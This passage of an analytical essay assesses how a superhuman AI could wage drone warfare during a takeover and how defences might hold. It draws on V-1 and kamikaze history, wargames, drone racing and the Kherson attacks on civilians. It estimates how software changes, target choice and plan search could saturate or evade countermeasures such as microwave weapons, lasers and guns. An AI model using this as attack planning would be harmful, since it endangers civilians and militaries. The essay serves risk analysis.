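Drones can also coordinate by using cameras to track one another. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist observed a group of six Russian drones with wings of different colours, which let them recognise each other by camera. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in groups of two to six, and they could select and attack targets without an operator's approval. This method needs no radio signal, but it works poorly in the dark or at a distance. It also shows only how a neighbouring drone moves, not what that drone has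 detected.

### Weapons that work without a radio link to attack

Guns, nets and interceptors work on radio-silent drones, and so do some weapons that damage electronics or blind cameras. An intense burst from a high-power microwave weapon drives currents through a drone's wiring and can burn out its chips. The beam is wide enough to hit many drones at once. Epirus, an American company, says its Leonidas microwave weapon disabled 49 drones with a single pulse at a demonstration in August 2025. Even if that is accurate, the demonstration doesn't show how well the weapon would work in combat or against shielded drones.

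Shielding could greatly shorten the range of microwave weapons. Microwave power falls with the square of distance, so a metal casing that let in only a hundredth of it would cut a weapon's range to a tenth, for example from 1 km to 100 m. *Drone Wars Endgame* argues that shielding is cheap for a drone that needs no radio, and that other drones could retract their antennas near the target. The post gives no test results, and a real drone needs openings for its cameras and motor wires, which let some energy in. Still, doing without radio, which defeats jamming, would also make a drone easier to shield.

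Lasers destroy drones one at a time by heating a spot until something fails. Suppose a laser reaches 2 km and needs five seconds per drone, including the time to aim at the next one. A propeller drone at 180 km/h crosses that distance in 40 seconds, so the laser could stop eight. It could stop two jet drones flying at 500 km/h. Reflective coatings or layers that burn away would reduce these numbers, and a drone could roll so that the beam never stayed on one spot. According to the post, swarms would overwhelm lasers for this reason. Rain and fog also weaken the beam.

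Dazzling a drone's camera takes a weaker laser than burning through its wing, and works from much further away. Filters help if the designer knows the laser's colour, and a second sensor, such as a small radar, helps even if the designer doesn't. Smoke hides the target, but it drifts away within minutes and some infrared cameras see through it. Decoys give the drone's software false targets, and developers respond by retraining it on new images.

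All three work best against drones that have to search for their targets. A drone that knows its target's coordinates can fly the last kilometre without seeing it. At 180 km/h this takes 20 seconds, and the cheap motion sensor described above would add an error of only about 2 m. Smoke might save a tank, which can drive away behind it, but it would do little to protect a fixed target such as a transformer.

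## Massed attacks of 1944–45: the V-1 and the kamikaze

Defenders have twice faced large numbers of weapons they couldn't stop by jamming. In 1944 Germany began firing thousands of V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that held its course with a gyroscope and compass and dived after a set distance. A few months later, Japanese kamikaze pilots began crashing their aircraft into American ships. In both campaigns, the defenders stopped a larger share of the attackers over time.

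### How London's defences improved

The mass attacks began on the night of 15 June 1944, when German crews launched 244 V-1s at London in 14 hours. About 100 a day then came within reach of the defences. Fighters chased them over the Channel and southern England. Guns fired from the North Downs, a line of hills south of London, and balloons behind the guns held up steel cables. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defences, wrote in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) that more than half the bombs that crossed the coast that month reached Greater London.

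The fighters and guns got in each other's way. According to Britain's official history, Collier's *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957), gunners had to hold their fire in clear weather so that fighters could hunt freely. In middling weather they could fire up to 8,000 feet, but had to stop if a fighter came in chasing a V-1. Everything moved too fast for people to follow these rules reliably. The V-1 also flew too high for the light guns and too low for the heavy ones, which couldn't turn quickly enough to follow it. In the first five weeks, guns destroyed fewer than a tenth of the V-1s the defenders observed.

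On 13 July Hill decided to move the guns to the coast and keep fighters out of their area. He didn't consult the Air Staff, who let him know that his reputation depended on the result. The heavy guns were ready by dawn on 17 July and the light guns two days later. This move and a second one to the Thames Estuary involved 23,000 people and 60,000 tons of stores.

The gunners also had new American equipment. The SCR-584 radar tracked each bomb, a predictor (an early computer) calculated where to aim, and a proximity fuze set off the shell when it came close enough to the bomb. When the guns were inland, shells with these fuzes could have endangered villages if they missed, but shells fired from the coast fell into the sea. The weekly results come from *The Flying Bomb*, Collier's chapter on the campaign.

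| Period in 1944 | Share of observed bombs destroyed |
|---|---|
| Week before 6 July | 41% |
| 6–13 July | 57% |
| First week with the guns on the coast | 50% |
| Third week of August | 74% |
| Fourth week of August | 62% |
| Last few days of firing from France | 83% |

The 57% baseline is higher than it would otherwise have been, because Allied bombing of storage depots had temporarily reduced the number of launches. On 28 August the defences destroyed 90 of the 97 bombs that approached, and only four reached London.

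Guns accounted for most of the improvement. The next table uses figures from *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to Collier's book, and rounds kills shared between different parts of the defence.

| Phase | Launched | Observed | Fighter kills | Gun kills | Balloon kills | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to mid-July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 925 | 261 | 55 | 1,270 |
| Mid-July to early September | 4,656 | 3,791 | 847 | 1,199 | 177 | 1,070 |
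| September to January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 72 | 332 | 0 | 66 |
| March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 4 | 87 | 0 | 13 |
| Whole campaign | 10,492 | 7,488 | 1,847 | 1,878 | 232 | 2,419 |

The share of observed bombs that the guns shot down rose from 9% in the first phase to 32%, 52% and finally 70%. Even so, the V-1 killed about 6,000 people. Nine-tenths of them died in London and its outskirts, a little over two for each bomb that reached the city. The V-1 also damaged 870,000 houses in the first 80 days, according to Time's *World Battlefronts Battle of England The Score for Robots*.

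British intelligence also had double agents send Germany false reports suggesting that too many bombs were landing in the north and west of London, so that German crews would shorten the range. It is hard to know how well this worked. On the first day of mass attacks, more than two-thirds of the bombs that reached Greater London fell south of the river, so the reports may only have discouraged the Germans from correcting an error they were already making.

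The defenders took about nine weeks from the first mass attack to reach 74%. That is fast, but they had started preparing well before the first bomb arrived. Intelligence had warned them, they had a plan for placing the guns, and they had been waiting for the new radar since February. They mainly had to move equipment, install it and train people to use it. A defence that still had to invent its radar and fuzes would have taken much longer.

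### A V-1 that changed every week

The V-1 hardly changed during the main campaign. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons*, Germany could not perfect its V-weapons quickly enough or build enough of them to avoid defeat. An attacker that redesigned its weapons weekly could have tried at least three improvements, some much easier than others.

The V-1 could not dodge, which made it easy for a predictor to calculate its path. If a shell took eight seconds to arrive, the bomb would fly more than a kilometre in that time. If the bomb also swerved sideways with an acceleration of 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity, it would miss its predicted position by

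½ × 2 × 8² = 64 m.

A proximity-fuzed shell had to pass within roughly 20 m of its target, so even a gentle weave would have saved many bombs, though it would have somewhat reduced their range and accuracy. In a modern drone, weaving could be a software change that an attacker might well make in a week.

A faster V-1 would have outrun many of the fighters. Ground crews had to remove armour and polish the wings to make their aircraft fast enough, and most pilots still had to dive from above to catch one. Gosslau, one of the V-1's engineers, later said that Germany could easily have fixed the defect that slowed it down. He said the High Command chose not to because it believed the slower bomb drew guns and fighters away from Normandy. But a change to the engine or airframe has to go through a factory, and such changes have usually taken months in Ukraine.

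The attacker could also change the direction of attack without redesigning anything. When Germany began launching V-1s from bombers over the North Sea, the defenders had to move their guns, first to the Thames Estuary and East Anglia and eventually to the Yorkshire coast, as Historic England's *Operation Diver* describes. On 24 December 1944 about 50 aircraft went round the northern end of the gun line to attack Manchester. Thirty bombs crossed the coast, the defences stopped none of them, and 37 people died. Hill ordered 60 heavy guns to that stretch of coast within hours. The defenders had already deployed more than 2,600 guns by mid-August, mainly to protect one city from bombs coming from a few known directions.

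These numbers give a rough idea of what successful redesigns could have gained. Between mid-July and early September, 1,569 bombs got past the defences. If redesigns had kept the guns' success rate at its earlier 9%, up to 2,430 would have got past, or 55% more, though fighters and balloons behind the guns would have stopped some of the extra bombs. If every layer had failed, all 3,791 observed bombs would have got past, 2.4 times the actual number.

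But on 28 August only seven of 97 got past, so if the defences had failed completely that day, 14 times as many would have got through. An attacker gains most from redesigning its weapons when the defence is already very good. A 90% interception rate shows that a defence works well against the current weapon, but a new version that defeated it completely would get ten times as many through.

### The kamikaze as a guided weapon

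The kamikaze is a closer precedent than the V-1 for drones that aim themselves, because the pilot did what terminal guidance does now: he chose a ship, followed its turns and steered until he hit it. After anti-ship missiles sank an Israeli destroyer in 1967, the US Navy saw the similarity between kamikazes and these missiles and commissioned *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* (Timenes, 1970). The study reports that kamikazes were seven to ten times as effective per sortie as conventional air attacks.

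| | Philippines, October 1944 to January 1945 | Okinawa, March to June 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Kamikaze sorties | 650 | 1,900 |
| Returned to base | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the rest that fighters stopped | 45% | 50% |
| Share of those remaining that gunfire stopped | 46% | 68% |
| Hits and damaging near misses | 174 | 279 |
| Successes per sortie | 27% | 15% |

The percentages for aircraft that returned, and for those that fighters and guns stopped, are Timenes's estimates. His gunfire figures also include pilots who missed. Kamikazes sank 23 or 25 ships at Okinawa (his tables differ) and put 90 ships out of action for more than a month. In the whole war they never sank a battleship, fleet carrier or cruiser.

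The US Navy responded partly by detecting the attackers earlier. It placed destroyers with radar at picket stations around Okinawa, as far as 60 miles from the main force, and each carried a team that directed fighters towards incoming aircraft. A second destroyer added firepower, and landing craft came along to help and ended up rescuing survivors. Destroyers, most of them on picket stations, received 37% of the attacks that reached the ships.

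The carriers also changed their mix of aircraft, and by the end of the war a fleet carrier had 70 to 90 fighters. Before one mass attack in April 1945, crews emptied the bombers of fuel and bombs and parked them below deck, and the force kept 60 fighters in the air. American raids on airfields destroyed about as many Japanese aircraft on the ground as the Allies shot down. Proximity fuzes helped here too. In the Philippines, 5-inch guns used 417 proximity-fuzed shells per kill, compared with 1,196 ordinary ones, though it was often hard to tell which gun had brought an aircraft down.

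Wartime analysts studied 477 kamikaze attacks to find out whether a ship should turn sharply when a plane dived at it. Ships could use their findings without new equipment. Timenes takes the results from a handbook by Philip Morse and George Kimball, two scientists who worked for the US Navy.

| | Attackers that hit a manoeuvring ship | Attackers that hit a ship on a steady course |
|---|---|---|
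| Large ships | 22% | 49% |
| Small ships | 36% | 26% |

Large ships did better when they turned, but small ships did worse, probably because the turn disturbed their gunners more than it disturbed the pilot. The analysts also advised captains to turn broadside to a plane diving from high altitude, so that more guns could fire, and end-on to one diving from low altitude, to present a smaller target. Defenders today could learn from drone attacks in the same way if they recorded enough of them.

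Gunfire protected ships partly by unnerving human pilots. Earlier in the war, guns on British merchant ships shot down only about 4% of the aircraft that attacked, but they were still worth having because bombers hit a ship less often when it was firing at them. Fear wouldn't spoil the aim of a drone flown by software. Guns also sometimes stopped a determined attacker too late. The destroyer escort *Oberrender* tracked a kamikaze by radar from 16 miles away and shot off one of its wings, but the aircraft's bomb still damaged the ship beyond repair.

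### What better pilots could have done

American learning explains only part of the fall from 27% to 15%, because the Japanese pilots were also getting worse. Japanese naval pilots averaged about 700 hours of flying at the start of the war and 100 by the end. Those trained only for suicide missions had 30 to 50 hours. Japan was also running out of aviation fuel. If the success rate had stayed at 27%, the kamikazes at Okinawa would have scored about 510 hits and damaging near misses instead of 279. The difference reflects both a better defence and a weaker attacker, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

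Copies of a superhuman AI would solve the shortage of pilots, though not of fuel. They would probably choose targets better too. Inexperienced kamikaze pilots often attacked the first sizeable ship they saw, which is one reason the pickets took so much punishment. No more than about 5% of the attackers that reached the ships at Okinawa chose a carrier. Timenes estimates the chance that one kamikaze would put a carrier out of action, if it could find one, as

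0.90 × 0.50 × 0.32 × 0.70 ≈ 0.10.

These are the chances that it didn't turn back, escaped the fighters, survived the guns and hit, and did enough damage. If each attacker's chance was independent, 22 of them would have had a

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

chance of disabling one carrier for about a month. The first mass attack at Okinawa involved 355 suicide sorties, enough to send 22 against each of the 16 carriers that had raided Japan that February.

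This calculation probably overstates what Japan could have achieved. Fighters defending carriers at sea usually stopped at least 60% of attackers rather than 50%, which alone would cut the chance per carrier to about 84%. The attack also lasted 36 hours, so surviving carriers could have withdrawn or called in more fighters. But the calculation suggests that better target selection, with the same aircraft, could have done far more damage than the kamikazes did. A drone's designer could make that change in software, by programming it to ignore the pickets.

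Changing the weapon was less successful. Japan built 755 Okas, rocket-powered glide bombs that a pilot steered into a ship so fast that gunners struggled to hit them. But a slow bomber had to carry each Oka to within about 30 km of its target. In the first raid, American fighters shot down all 18 bombers, and none of the bombs reached the fleet. Ships later reported seeing only 13 Okas in flight, four of which hit. The Oka was harder to stop at the last layer of defence but very vulnerable to an earlier one. An AI might have foreseen this, since the designers knew the bomber's speed and the bomb's range.

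Japan also misjudged the results of its attacks. The escort pilots who were supposed to report them were busy trying to survive and greatly exaggerated the damage. Their commanders therefore underestimated the American fleet.

### Attackers with smaller industries

Germany and Japan were both being outproduced. In 1944 the United States built about two and a half times as many aircraft as Germany and three and a half times as many as Japan. The defenders could therefore bring in more guns, replace lost fighters and take damaged ships out of service for repairs. This makes the campaigns better guides to a build-up, in which the AI starts with little industry, than to a handover.

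But even a losing attacker can accumulate a large force. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, it had about 5,350 aircraft ready for suicide attacks on an invasion fleet. At the Okinawa rate, they would have scored nearly 800 hits and damaging near misses. The real rate might have been lower because many were slow training aircraft, but the pilots would have had a much shorter flight and crowded troopships to aim at.

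## What wargames, exercises and flight tests have shown

No fleet since 1945 has faced suicide attacks on the scale of Okinawa, so armed forces study massed drones mainly through simulations, wargames and field exercises. In a simulation, a computer calculates the result from fixed rules. In a wargame, people make each side's decisions and umpires decide the outcome. In a field exercise, real troops operate with pretend weapons.

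### Eight drones against a destroyer

*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a study by eight master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, models an attack by eight small explosive drones on an American destroyer near a foreign port. The students built the model in a spreadsheet and ran it 500 times. Four of the drones home in on radar signals, and people steer the other four by remote control. The ship has a 40% chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 m, then 50% at 500 m and 60% at 250 m. Its machine guns and rapid-fire Phalanx guns shoot at the drones it has detected, and each drone that survives has a 90% chance of hitting the ship.

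On average, 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship. When the students sent ten, 5.4 hit, so 25% more drones produced 41% more hits. The guns shot down between four and five drones in both cases, which means they were already close to saturation against eight, and most of the extra drones got through.

Detection set a limit that better guns couldn't remove. The chance that the ship never detected a particular drone was

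0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%,

so even perfect guns would have let ten drones score about 10 × 0.12 × 0.9 ≈ 1.1 hits. When the students gave the ship guns far better than any real upgrade could provide, the average fell only to 1.3. They also costed more realistic improvements for the whole fleet of 62 destroyers over 12 years.

| Defences | Average hits from eight drones | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing guns | 3.82 | none |
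| More Phalanx guns | 2.50 | $816 million |
| More Phalanx guns and jamming | 1.56 | $1,844 million |
| More Phalanx guns, jamming and radar decoys | 1.12 | $2,862 million |

The ship does badly partly because the students left out many of its weapons. They assumed it would detect the drones too late to use its missiles or its 5-inch gun, which could also endanger nearby civilians, and that its jammer wouldn't work on drones without major changes. Many of the inputs are placeholders, which kept the work unclassified. Real destroyers used their missiles against Houthi drones in the Red Sea, and *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) says the Houthi campaign failed to do major damage to the US Navy. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how saturation works than about how many drones it would take to hit a real ship.

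### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military spent $250 million on a wargame that combined computer simulation with live exercises. Blue, an American force, faced Red, an invented state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue couldn't intercept them, then struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and explosive boats. By the usual account, the attack sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

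The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They also restricted Red, for example by making it switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Restarting made sense for training, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise the rest of the operation. But only the opening attack is much use as evidence of how an unrestricted enemy would have done.

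That attack supports the premises about surprise and saturation, though it was a single run and used missiles and boats rather than drones. It needed only a good human commander, and a superhuman AI might find such plans more often. But Blue's mistake was expecting the enemy to wait, and a fleet can correct that without knowing how clever the enemy is.

### Wargames about Taiwan

The tabletop exercise in CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) aimed to develop new ways of using drones in a war over Taiwan, not to test who would win. Drawing on the exercise and three recent wars, CNAS concludes that China is better placed to use drones because it already has a large and varied fleet. American drones would have to fly much further, which makes them more expensive. CNAS doesn't think drones alone would win the war.

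TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that swarms of fairly cheap, networked drones were decisive in defending Taiwan in US Air Force wargames. This is compatible with the CNAS conclusion if the games gave the United States swarms that it didn't yet own. It also suggests that an AI would have difficulty if it had to move ground robots across a sea, because it would be the invader.

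Pettyjohn and Campbell, who also work at CNAS, ran a game that comes closer to testing a defence against mass drone attack. Three teams each planned the defence of Yonaguni, a small Japanese island near Taiwan, and of a group of airbases on Mindanao in the Philippines. The teams had limited numbers of lasers, guns, jammers, interceptor drones and microwave weapons. The organisers had scripted six Chinese attacks.

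| Place | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonaguni | 18 propeller drones in three salvos | An uncrewed boat carrying small attack drones | A swarm of about 220 FPV drones |
| Mindanao | 20 jet drones in four salvos | 35 jet drones, four cruise missiles and a ballistic missile | 30 autonomous jet drones at once |

On Yonaguni, which covers less than 11 square miles, the defenders' positions could protect one another, and the defenders had ample defences against the first two attacks. The bases on Mindanao are about 100 miles apart, so each needed its own defences, and there were too few for all of them. Spreading out on Mindanao multiplied the number of sites to defend, although it is one of the main ways to survive in Biddle's account of modern war.

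Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that some drones will always get through. They expect most strikes to suppress American forces by putting them on the defensive rather than to destroy them. Large salvos and autonomous swarms could overwhelm weapons that engage one drone at a time. They consider microwave weapons the only effective way to stop a swarm of small drones at once, though these work only at very short range.

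The game's design helped each side in some ways. It began 42 days into a war, when both countries had used up most of their best long-range missiles and interceptors, which left the defenders more exposed to drones. But the attackers followed a script, so they couldn't aim for the weakest point in a team's plan, as a competent enemy would. The largest attack in the game was also small compared with the nearly 1,000 drones that Russia launched on 24 March 2026.

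Less is public about the Pentagon's own games. In December 2025 the New York Times editorial board described a classified assessment called the "Overmatch brief". According to the drone news site DroneXL's summary of the editorial, American forces consistently lost in wargames against China, and the editorial blamed their reliance on expensive, vulnerable weapons. Outsiders can't check the rules or find out how often drones decided the result. China would also fight with missiles, ships, jammers and hackers, so drones alone can't explain these defeats. DroneXL also reports that a Chinese air force colonel called recent swarm tests a "very important step" towards true swarming, which implies that China hadn't achieved it yet.

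### Drones against ground forces

In May 2025 more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made about 30 other strikes in roughly half a day. The NATO troops they faced reportedly walked in the open and left tents and vehicles uncovered.

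The Ukrainians had years of practice, while their opponents had never faced this kind of warfare. Hedgehog is therefore good evidence that an unprepared army is very vulnerable to drones, even when people fly them. Two Ukrainian brigades with nets, jammers and dispersed vehicles would presumably have lost much less. The reported losses also depend on how the umpires allowed for jamming, misses and warheads that fail to explode, all of which are common in actual combat.

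*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, RAND, 2020) adapted the rules of a commercial board game to study robotic combat vehicles. Players commanded company-sized American and Russian forces, usually 100 to 200 soldiers, in two games, one without the new AI systems and one with them. They found it easy to exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles, which did worse than crewed or fully autonomous ones. They often used the robots as bait to make the enemy open fire and reveal its position.

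This suggests that an AI with autonomous vehicles would avoid a weakness of today's remote-controlled ones. However, Tarraf and colleagues wrote vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so the result partly follows from what they already believed. Each kind of game was also played only once, so luck or a single player's decisions could have affected the result a lot. The use of robots as bait is more informative, because the players came up with it themselves and an AI with cheap drones could do the same on a much larger scale.

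### Racing drones

The clearest evidence of machine skill comes from drone racing. In 2023 a team from the University of Zurich and Intel reported in *Nature* that its AI pilot, Swift, had beaten three human champions. Swift learned to fly in simulation, then raced a real drone through seven gates using only a camera, motion sensors and a small computer on board. It won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time. The margin was narrow, since two equally good pilots would produce a result at least that favourable to Swift about one time in five, but the AI had at least matched the best human pilots.

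Swift's advantage came partly from its faster reactions. It took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 milliseconds for an expert pilot. At 100 km/h, a drone travels 1.1 m in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 m in 220.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won the contest for autonomous drones at a race in Abu Dhabi, then beat three human pilots, all former champions of the Drone Champions League, in a knockout. It reached nearly 96 km/h and, like a human pilot's drone, had a single forward-facing camera.

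Racing is still much easier than combat. The gates are fixed, and the team knows the course beforehand and can practise it in simulation as often as it likes. Nobody jams the drone, shoots at it or hides the finish line. A race lasts seconds or minutes, so navigation errors have little time to build up, and a drone that crashes only loses the race. A combat drone has to find a target that may be under a net, decide whether it is a decoy and cope with smoke or rain, perhaps after flying for hours.

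These races do show that software small enough to fit on a drone can already fly as well as a champion pilot. A superhuman AI therefore wouldn't need to put copies of itself on its drones, or keep a link to each one, for them to fly expertly. But defenders can put the same software in their interceptor drones, and better flying doesn't help a drone that is too slow to catch or escape its opponent.

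### Who writes the rules

In every wargame, people decide what can happen. In an Atlantic Council wargame about American underwater drones, a former defence intelligence analyst led the Chinese team, a former Pentagon executive led the American team, and a third team of former officials and other experts judged the results. Such people know a lot about existing forces, but if a player proposes something unfamiliar, its success depends on whether the judges find it plausible.

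Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said afterwards that American officers had played through the war with Japan so often at the Naval War College that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikazes. Kamikaze attacks required no new technology, yet the players had not anticipated them. A superhuman AI would presumably think of more such tactics than Japan did.

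Many organisers deliberately make exercises hard for the defenders, because one that everyone passes teaches very little. Repeated defeats in wargames are therefore weaker evidence than repeated defeats in war. Equipment tests, by contrast, are often too easy. Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that the Pentagon's testing creates false confidence, because testers often use poor imitations of enemy drones and run unrealistic trials of electromagnetic weapons. This is another reason for caution about demonstrations such as the one in which a microwave weapon disabled 49 drones.

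The public also sees only some of the results. Companies advertise successful trials, and officials who want money for drone defence have a reason to publicise failures. In 2023 an F-16 flown by AI practised dogfights against one flown by a person. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the tests in 2024 but did not say who won.

### Could a game include a superhuman player?

None of these games had a superhuman player, and no existing AI could direct a whole war at that level, though AI can already outperform skilled humans in narrower contests. In 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, but the simulation gave it its opponent's exact position.

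An AI could also train on a simulation of a much larger battle, but it might learn to exploit errors in the simulation rather than to defeat the enemy. Walton and colleagues saw something similar when their computer protected a target with drones that were almost certainly dead. A stronger AI would probably find more errors of this kind, such as a gap in radar cover that exists only in the software. People would have to check its winning plans against the real world, and the most original plans would be the hardest to check.

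Organisers could instead let an ordinary Red team cheat. It could see Blue's entire plan, take weeks over each decision and replay the battle until it found an attack that worked. Suppose that 10% of the plans a good staff might draw up would defeat a particular defence. A Red team with one independent attempt would win 10% of the time, but the chance of finding at least one winning plan in 20 attempts would be

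1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A defence that wins nine games out of ten against competent officers could still be weak against an enemy that searches thousands of plans before it attacks. This method would test the value of better planning and better information, but it couldn't test inventions that nobody on the Red team can think of.

Researchers could also have novices, serving officers and the best available planners each play Red in the same game, and measure how much Red's results improve with skill. If the best planners did barely better than the ordinary officers, a superhuman planner might not do much better either, at least with the same weapons and rules. None of the games described above included that comparison.

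## Defending whole populations rather than bases and fleets

The destroyers, airbases and small island in those wargames were all targets that defenders could surround with weapons. A country's people live all over its territory, so protecting them takes area defence, which needs far more equipment against the same drones.

### How many teams it takes

Suppose an air-defence team can stop drones within 5 km of its position. It covers

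π × 5² ≈ 79 km².

Covering a country of 600,000 km², about the size of Ukraine, would take roughly 9,200 such teams, while a hundred bases would need 100. Dividing the country's area by the area each team covers gives about 7,600, but the teams' circles must overlap to leave no gaps, and the most efficient pattern takes about 21% more. If each team needed 15 people to work around the clock, the country would need almost 140,000 people for this job alone.

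Defenders would need fewer teams if they covered only towns. If 70% of the population lived on 3% of the land (18,000 km²), about 230 teams could cover that area, again ignoring overlap. The real number would be higher, because even a small town needs a whole team. The other 30% of the population and the power lines between towns would have no cover.

Warning time matters just as much. An interceptor drone flying at 300 km/h takes a minute to reach the edge of a circle with a 5 km radius. The area a team can protect with one grows with the square of the flying time that the warning allows.

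| Flying time available | Radius | Area per team | Teams for 600,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 30,600 |
| 1 minute | 5 km | 79 km² | 7,600 |
| 2 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 1,900 |
| 4 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 480 |

A Shahed may fly over defended territory for hours, so better radar and more microphones could replace thousands of the teams defending against it. Radar and microphones would help much less against small drones launched a few kilometres from their targets.

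A defence that covers the whole country can also be overwhelmed at a single point. If each team can stop ten drones, 7,600 teams could stop 76,000 that arrived evenly spread across the country, but only ten of 100 that all flew to one town. Stopping 100 drones at any of 100 bases would take 1,000 teams. Stopping 100 drones anywhere in the country would take 76,000 teams, unless neighbouring teams could reach far enough to help.

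### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

The best evidence on what happens to civilians under constant drone attack comes from Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro River from Russian forces. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on 124 videos whose locations investigators confirmed and on interviews with 91 people. The Commission concluded that Russian drone operators had been deliberately attacking civilians since July 2024, and that these attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Most of the drones were commercial models that Russian units had modified to drop explosives.

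Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) found the same pattern in a second report that October, along more than 300 km of river where local authorities reported over 200 dead and 2,000 injured. The Commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but it could not reach the area and Russia did not answer its letters.

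Russian Telegram channels published a map of a "red zone" in which they said any movement was a target. The zone covered about 45.5 km², less than one team's circle in the calculation above, although the attacks reached well beyond it. Ukrainian forces held the city throughout but still couldn't keep drones away from people there. One team per 79 km² is far too few against small drones launched from just across a river.

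People protected themselves mainly by staying out of sight. They remained indoors, went out on cloudy days and walked under trees, and one woman stopped hanging out her laundry because it would show that somebody lived there. These precautions worked only some of the time. A man who hid under a tree still suffered serious leg injuries, and by 2025 residents were reporting drones at night and in bad weather. Drones also broke through roofs and started fires, then stayed overhead so that nobody could put the fires out.

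Even so, most attacks killed nobody. In August 2024, the regional governor said that Russia had made about 3,300 drone attacks in 30 days, killing seven people and injuring 112, or about one death for every 470 attacks. The attacks intensified later, and some were presumably aimed at buildings or vehicles, so this rate is only a rough guide to how hard it is to kill people who know they are in danger and can take cover.

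The attacks were much more effective at making places unliveable. Thousands of people left, and local authorities said some areas were almost empty. Shops, pharmacies and bus services closed. Drones hit ambulances, fire engines and a public centre where villagers charged their phones. One repaired ambulance lasted 12 days before a drone damaged it again, and an injured man had to walk for about two hours to meet another ambulance. The Commission concluded that the attacks were meant to drive people out. If an AI attacked everywhere at once, people driven from their homes might have nowhere safer to go.

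### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Stuart Russell. In it, tiny autonomous drones find people by their faces and kill them with an explosive charge. The film started an argument about whether anyone could protect civilians from such weapons. Scharre replied in IEEE Spectrum that it was "very much science fiction", as quoted by his think tank, CNAS (2017).

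Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He disputed the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, and that terrorists could get military-grade weapons and use them in large coordinated attacks. In passages reprinted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. He thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. His reassurance therefore depended on governments controlling the better weapons and the means of mass-producing them.

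In *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018), Russell, Aguirre and colleagues answered that autonomy removes the usual limit on the scale of an attack, because a few people could launch any number of weapons that need no pilots. They noted that the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, was already in mass production. They expected its successors to become cheaper than AK-47 rifles, and doubted that anyone could quickly develop cheap defences for wide areas.

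Russell and his co-authors were closer to the truth about production. They expected output to rise dramatically once drones became autonomous, but it rose while people still flew almost all of them. Governments bought the drones to use against armies, as Scharre would have expected. Kherson shows that this purpose gives civilians little protection, since an army can turn the same drones on them.

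Controls on sales have not worked well either. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the drones used in Kherson, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and barred its dealers from selling drones in either country or for combat use. China added export controls in 2023 and 2024. Russian units kept using DJI drones, though an army can evade such rules more easily than a terrorist group can.

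Scharre has so far been right about terrorists, who are not publicly known to have carried out a mass attack with autonomous drones. Founders Pledge reports that a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about an autonomous assassination by 2025 resolved "no". But forecasters there now give a 75% chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. We can infer little about a superhuman AI from the limits on terrorists, because it would have the technical skill they lack and might control factories.

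The dispute about defences is harder to settle. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Scharre lists jamming, microwaves, interceptor drones, nets and bullets, and predicts that investment in countermeasures will grow with the threat. Investment has grown, and Ukraine now stops most of the long-range drones that Russia sends. Nets also work against some small drones, but chicken wire over a window wouldn't protect people from a drone that sets fire to their roof.

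Russell and colleagues cite the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940–41. By their count, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties. By August 1944, British defences were stopping most of the V-1s they observed. The Blitz is good evidence that an effective defence can take years to build, but not that one is impossible. It also shows that a population can survive heavy bombing, since German bombs killed a little over 40,000 people in those nine months, less than 0.1% of the British population.

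Many defences that suit a base are also hard to use in a city. Gunners firing over streets may hit the people they are protecting. Buildings block radar and partly shield drones from microwave weapons. Weaver, a computer security researcher who took the film's warning seriously, points out in Lawfare that governments can't put systems classified as secret all over cities or in the backs of police cars. He wanted them to fund research early so that factories could produce defences quickly when needed.

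### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

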